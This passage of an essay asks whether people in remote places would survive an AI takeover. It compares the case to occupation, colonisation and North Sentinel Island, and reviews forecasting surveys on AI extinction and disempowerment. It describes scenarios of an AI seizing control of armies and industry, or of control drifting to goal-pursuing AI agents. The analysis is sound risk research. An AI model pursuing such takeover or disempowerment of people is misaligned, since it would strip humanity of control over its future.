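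But most Dutch people survived the five years of German occupation. Germany wanted the country's farms and factories and had no plan to kill everyone in it. The Dutch government had escaped to London, and Allied armies from Britain, Canada, the United States and Poland freed the country. They drove the Germans out of the south in 1944 and accepted the surrender of those in the rest of the country in 1945. These armies could come because Germany had never controlled Britain or North America.

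The Dutch case shows how little it can take to win control and also how control can be undone. If an AI controlled only one continent, people on the others might cut their connections, destroy its power supply or build defences. If it controlled every place with an army or a factory, no outside force would be left to do this. Remote villagers would still be beyond its control, but they could hardly liberate anyone, because resistance depends more on where weapons and industry are than on where people are.

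Another AI could rescue people from a hostile one. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, which also gives objections to each argument, includes the suggestion that people could keep track of which AI systems are trustworthy and make them compete for users. If there were several powerful systems, some might then remain outside the hostile AI's control. This would help only if some of them remained loyal to people, and the evidence that leading models make similar mistakes is a reason to doubt that they would fail independently.

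Control might also pass to AI without any attack. AI Impacts compares humanity to a child king such as Henry VI of England, who inherited the throne as a baby. Such a king has the official power, but his advisers understand the decisions and he does not. People could end up in a similar position if they let AI systems run companies, ministries and armies because the systems do it better. The objection listed beside this argument is that people already use software that is far better than they are at particular tasks, and they have not lost power to it. That is true of a route planner, which has no goals of its own, but it is less reassuring about agents that pursue goals.

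### What happened to conquered peoples

Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out, and most colonised countries eventually became independent. This history is a more general reason to think that the loser of a conflict with a far stronger opponent will survive. AI Impacts mentions it as an objection to the "second species" argument, which holds that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so AI with superior abilities would dominate humans.

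The record of independence is less encouraging if one counts peoples instead of countries. India and Ghana regained control from rulers who had always been a small minority. In the United States, Canada and Australia, independence went to the settlers. The Indigenous peoples survived the loss of most of their population, and many of their nations govern themselves to some extent today, but they never regained control of these countries. The outcome seems to have depended largely on whether the newcomers wanted the people's labour or their land.

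An AI with robots would have little use for human labour, so the settler colonies are the closer comparison. The colonial powers also gave up their empires partly because colonised people organised and fought, because the world wars had exhausted Europe, and because many voters at home came to think empire was wrong. People under an AI could organise too, but they could not count on the AI becoming exhausted or on a sympathetic public at home.

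None of this makes extinction more likely than survival. In nearly every conquest of one human society by another, some of the conquered people survived. But all humans have the same basic biological needs, so land that could support the conquerors could also support the people they conquered. Land taken for European farms, for example, could still grow food for a Native American family that managed to stay. An AI does not eat, drink or breathe, so its own needs would not require it to keep the land habitable.

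### North Sentinel Island

North Sentinel Island lies in the Bay of Bengal and belongs to India. Nobody has counted its inhabitants, but estimates are usually between 50 and 200. They hunt and fish and have rejected almost all contact. Indian law forbids anyone to come within about 9 km of the island. After the 2004 tsunami, the authorities sent a helicopter to look for survivors, and a man on the beach aimed an arrow at it. In 2018, islanders killed an American missionary who had landed illegally.

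The island is good evidence for the forecasters' claim about motive. India, with well over a billion people, a navy and nuclear weapons, could remove the islanders in a day, but it leaves them alone. The islanders are no threat, their land is worth little to anyone else, and many Indians think they have a right to be left in peace. Powerful neighbours are not always so restrained. The Great Andamanese, who lived on larger islands nearby, numbered several thousand when the British founded a settlement there in 1858. Disease and violence reduced them to a few dozen.

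The Sentinelese decide how they live from day to day, which is worth a good deal, but they have no influence over whether they can go on doing so. Their safety depends on an Indian law they have never heard of, and they may not know that India exists. If the Indian government wanted their island for a naval base, they could not vote against it, bargain over it or win a battle to prevent it. They would probably learn of the decision when the ships arrived.

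Suppose an AI took over the world and left a few such places alone, because it did not need them or placed some small value on human life. Humanity would have survived by the tournament's definition, provided at least 5,000 people were left. RAND's team would also have been right that people are hard to wipe out. But people would have lost control, as they would have even if the AI had left all 8.3 billion of them alive and comfortable.

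Dispersal protects people from extinction much better than from losing power over the future. The species could survive through one group that the AI misses or spares, but keeping power would take enough people, machines and knowledge to resist the AI or rebuild after it. These are concentrated in cities and industrial regions, where the AI would be strongest.

### What forecasters have counted since 2022

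The tournament's forecasters stopped updating their figures on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, it found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI. Their low figures depended on how fast they expected AI to progress and on how hard they thought it would be to kill people in places like the Sahara. The first judgment now looks too cautious, but that doesn't mean the second was wrong.

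The follow-up survey helps to separate doubts that AGI would arrive in time from doubts that it would cause extinction. The superforecasters who answered it had originally given a median 0.225% chance of extinction through AI by 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, they gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, though this question covered extinction from any cause. Much of their original confidence seems to have rested on doubts about AGI's arrival, but they still thought extinction unlikely if it did arrive.

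The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of a newer panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying 80% by 75% gives roughly a 60% chance by 2065. This panel defines AGI differently from the 2022 survey, but most experts no longer see the condition that AGI arrives by 2070 as remote.

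The same panel's latest risk forecasts are about catastrophe, defined as in the 2022 tournament. In the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, conducted in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best people at physical and mental tasks, so it might also be able to do without human maintainers. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before any event killed enough people to count as a catastrophe.

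The 2022 medians give a rough idea of whether forecasters then expected people in remote places to survive a catastrophe, though none of these figures measures that directly. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and of extinction at 0.38%. The second is 18% of the first, which suggests that if AI killed a tenth of humanity, they saw nearly a one-in-five chance that it would go on to kill almost everyone. A ratio of two medians need not match any individual's view, but this one is surprisingly high for a group so confident that distance would protect people.

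Other well-known figures combine extinction with loss of control. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that gave each of 2,778 AI researchers one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One version asked specifically about people's inability to control future AI, and another set a limit of 100 years. For the version with neither condition, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That paper also reports that the audience of a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question beforehand, though people who attend such an event are not typical.

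Two researchers could have given the same answer of 5%, one thinking of everyone dying and the other of eight billion people living on under an AI's control. Even if the argument from the Sahara and the uncontacted tribes is correct, it would give only the first researcher a reason to choose a lower number.
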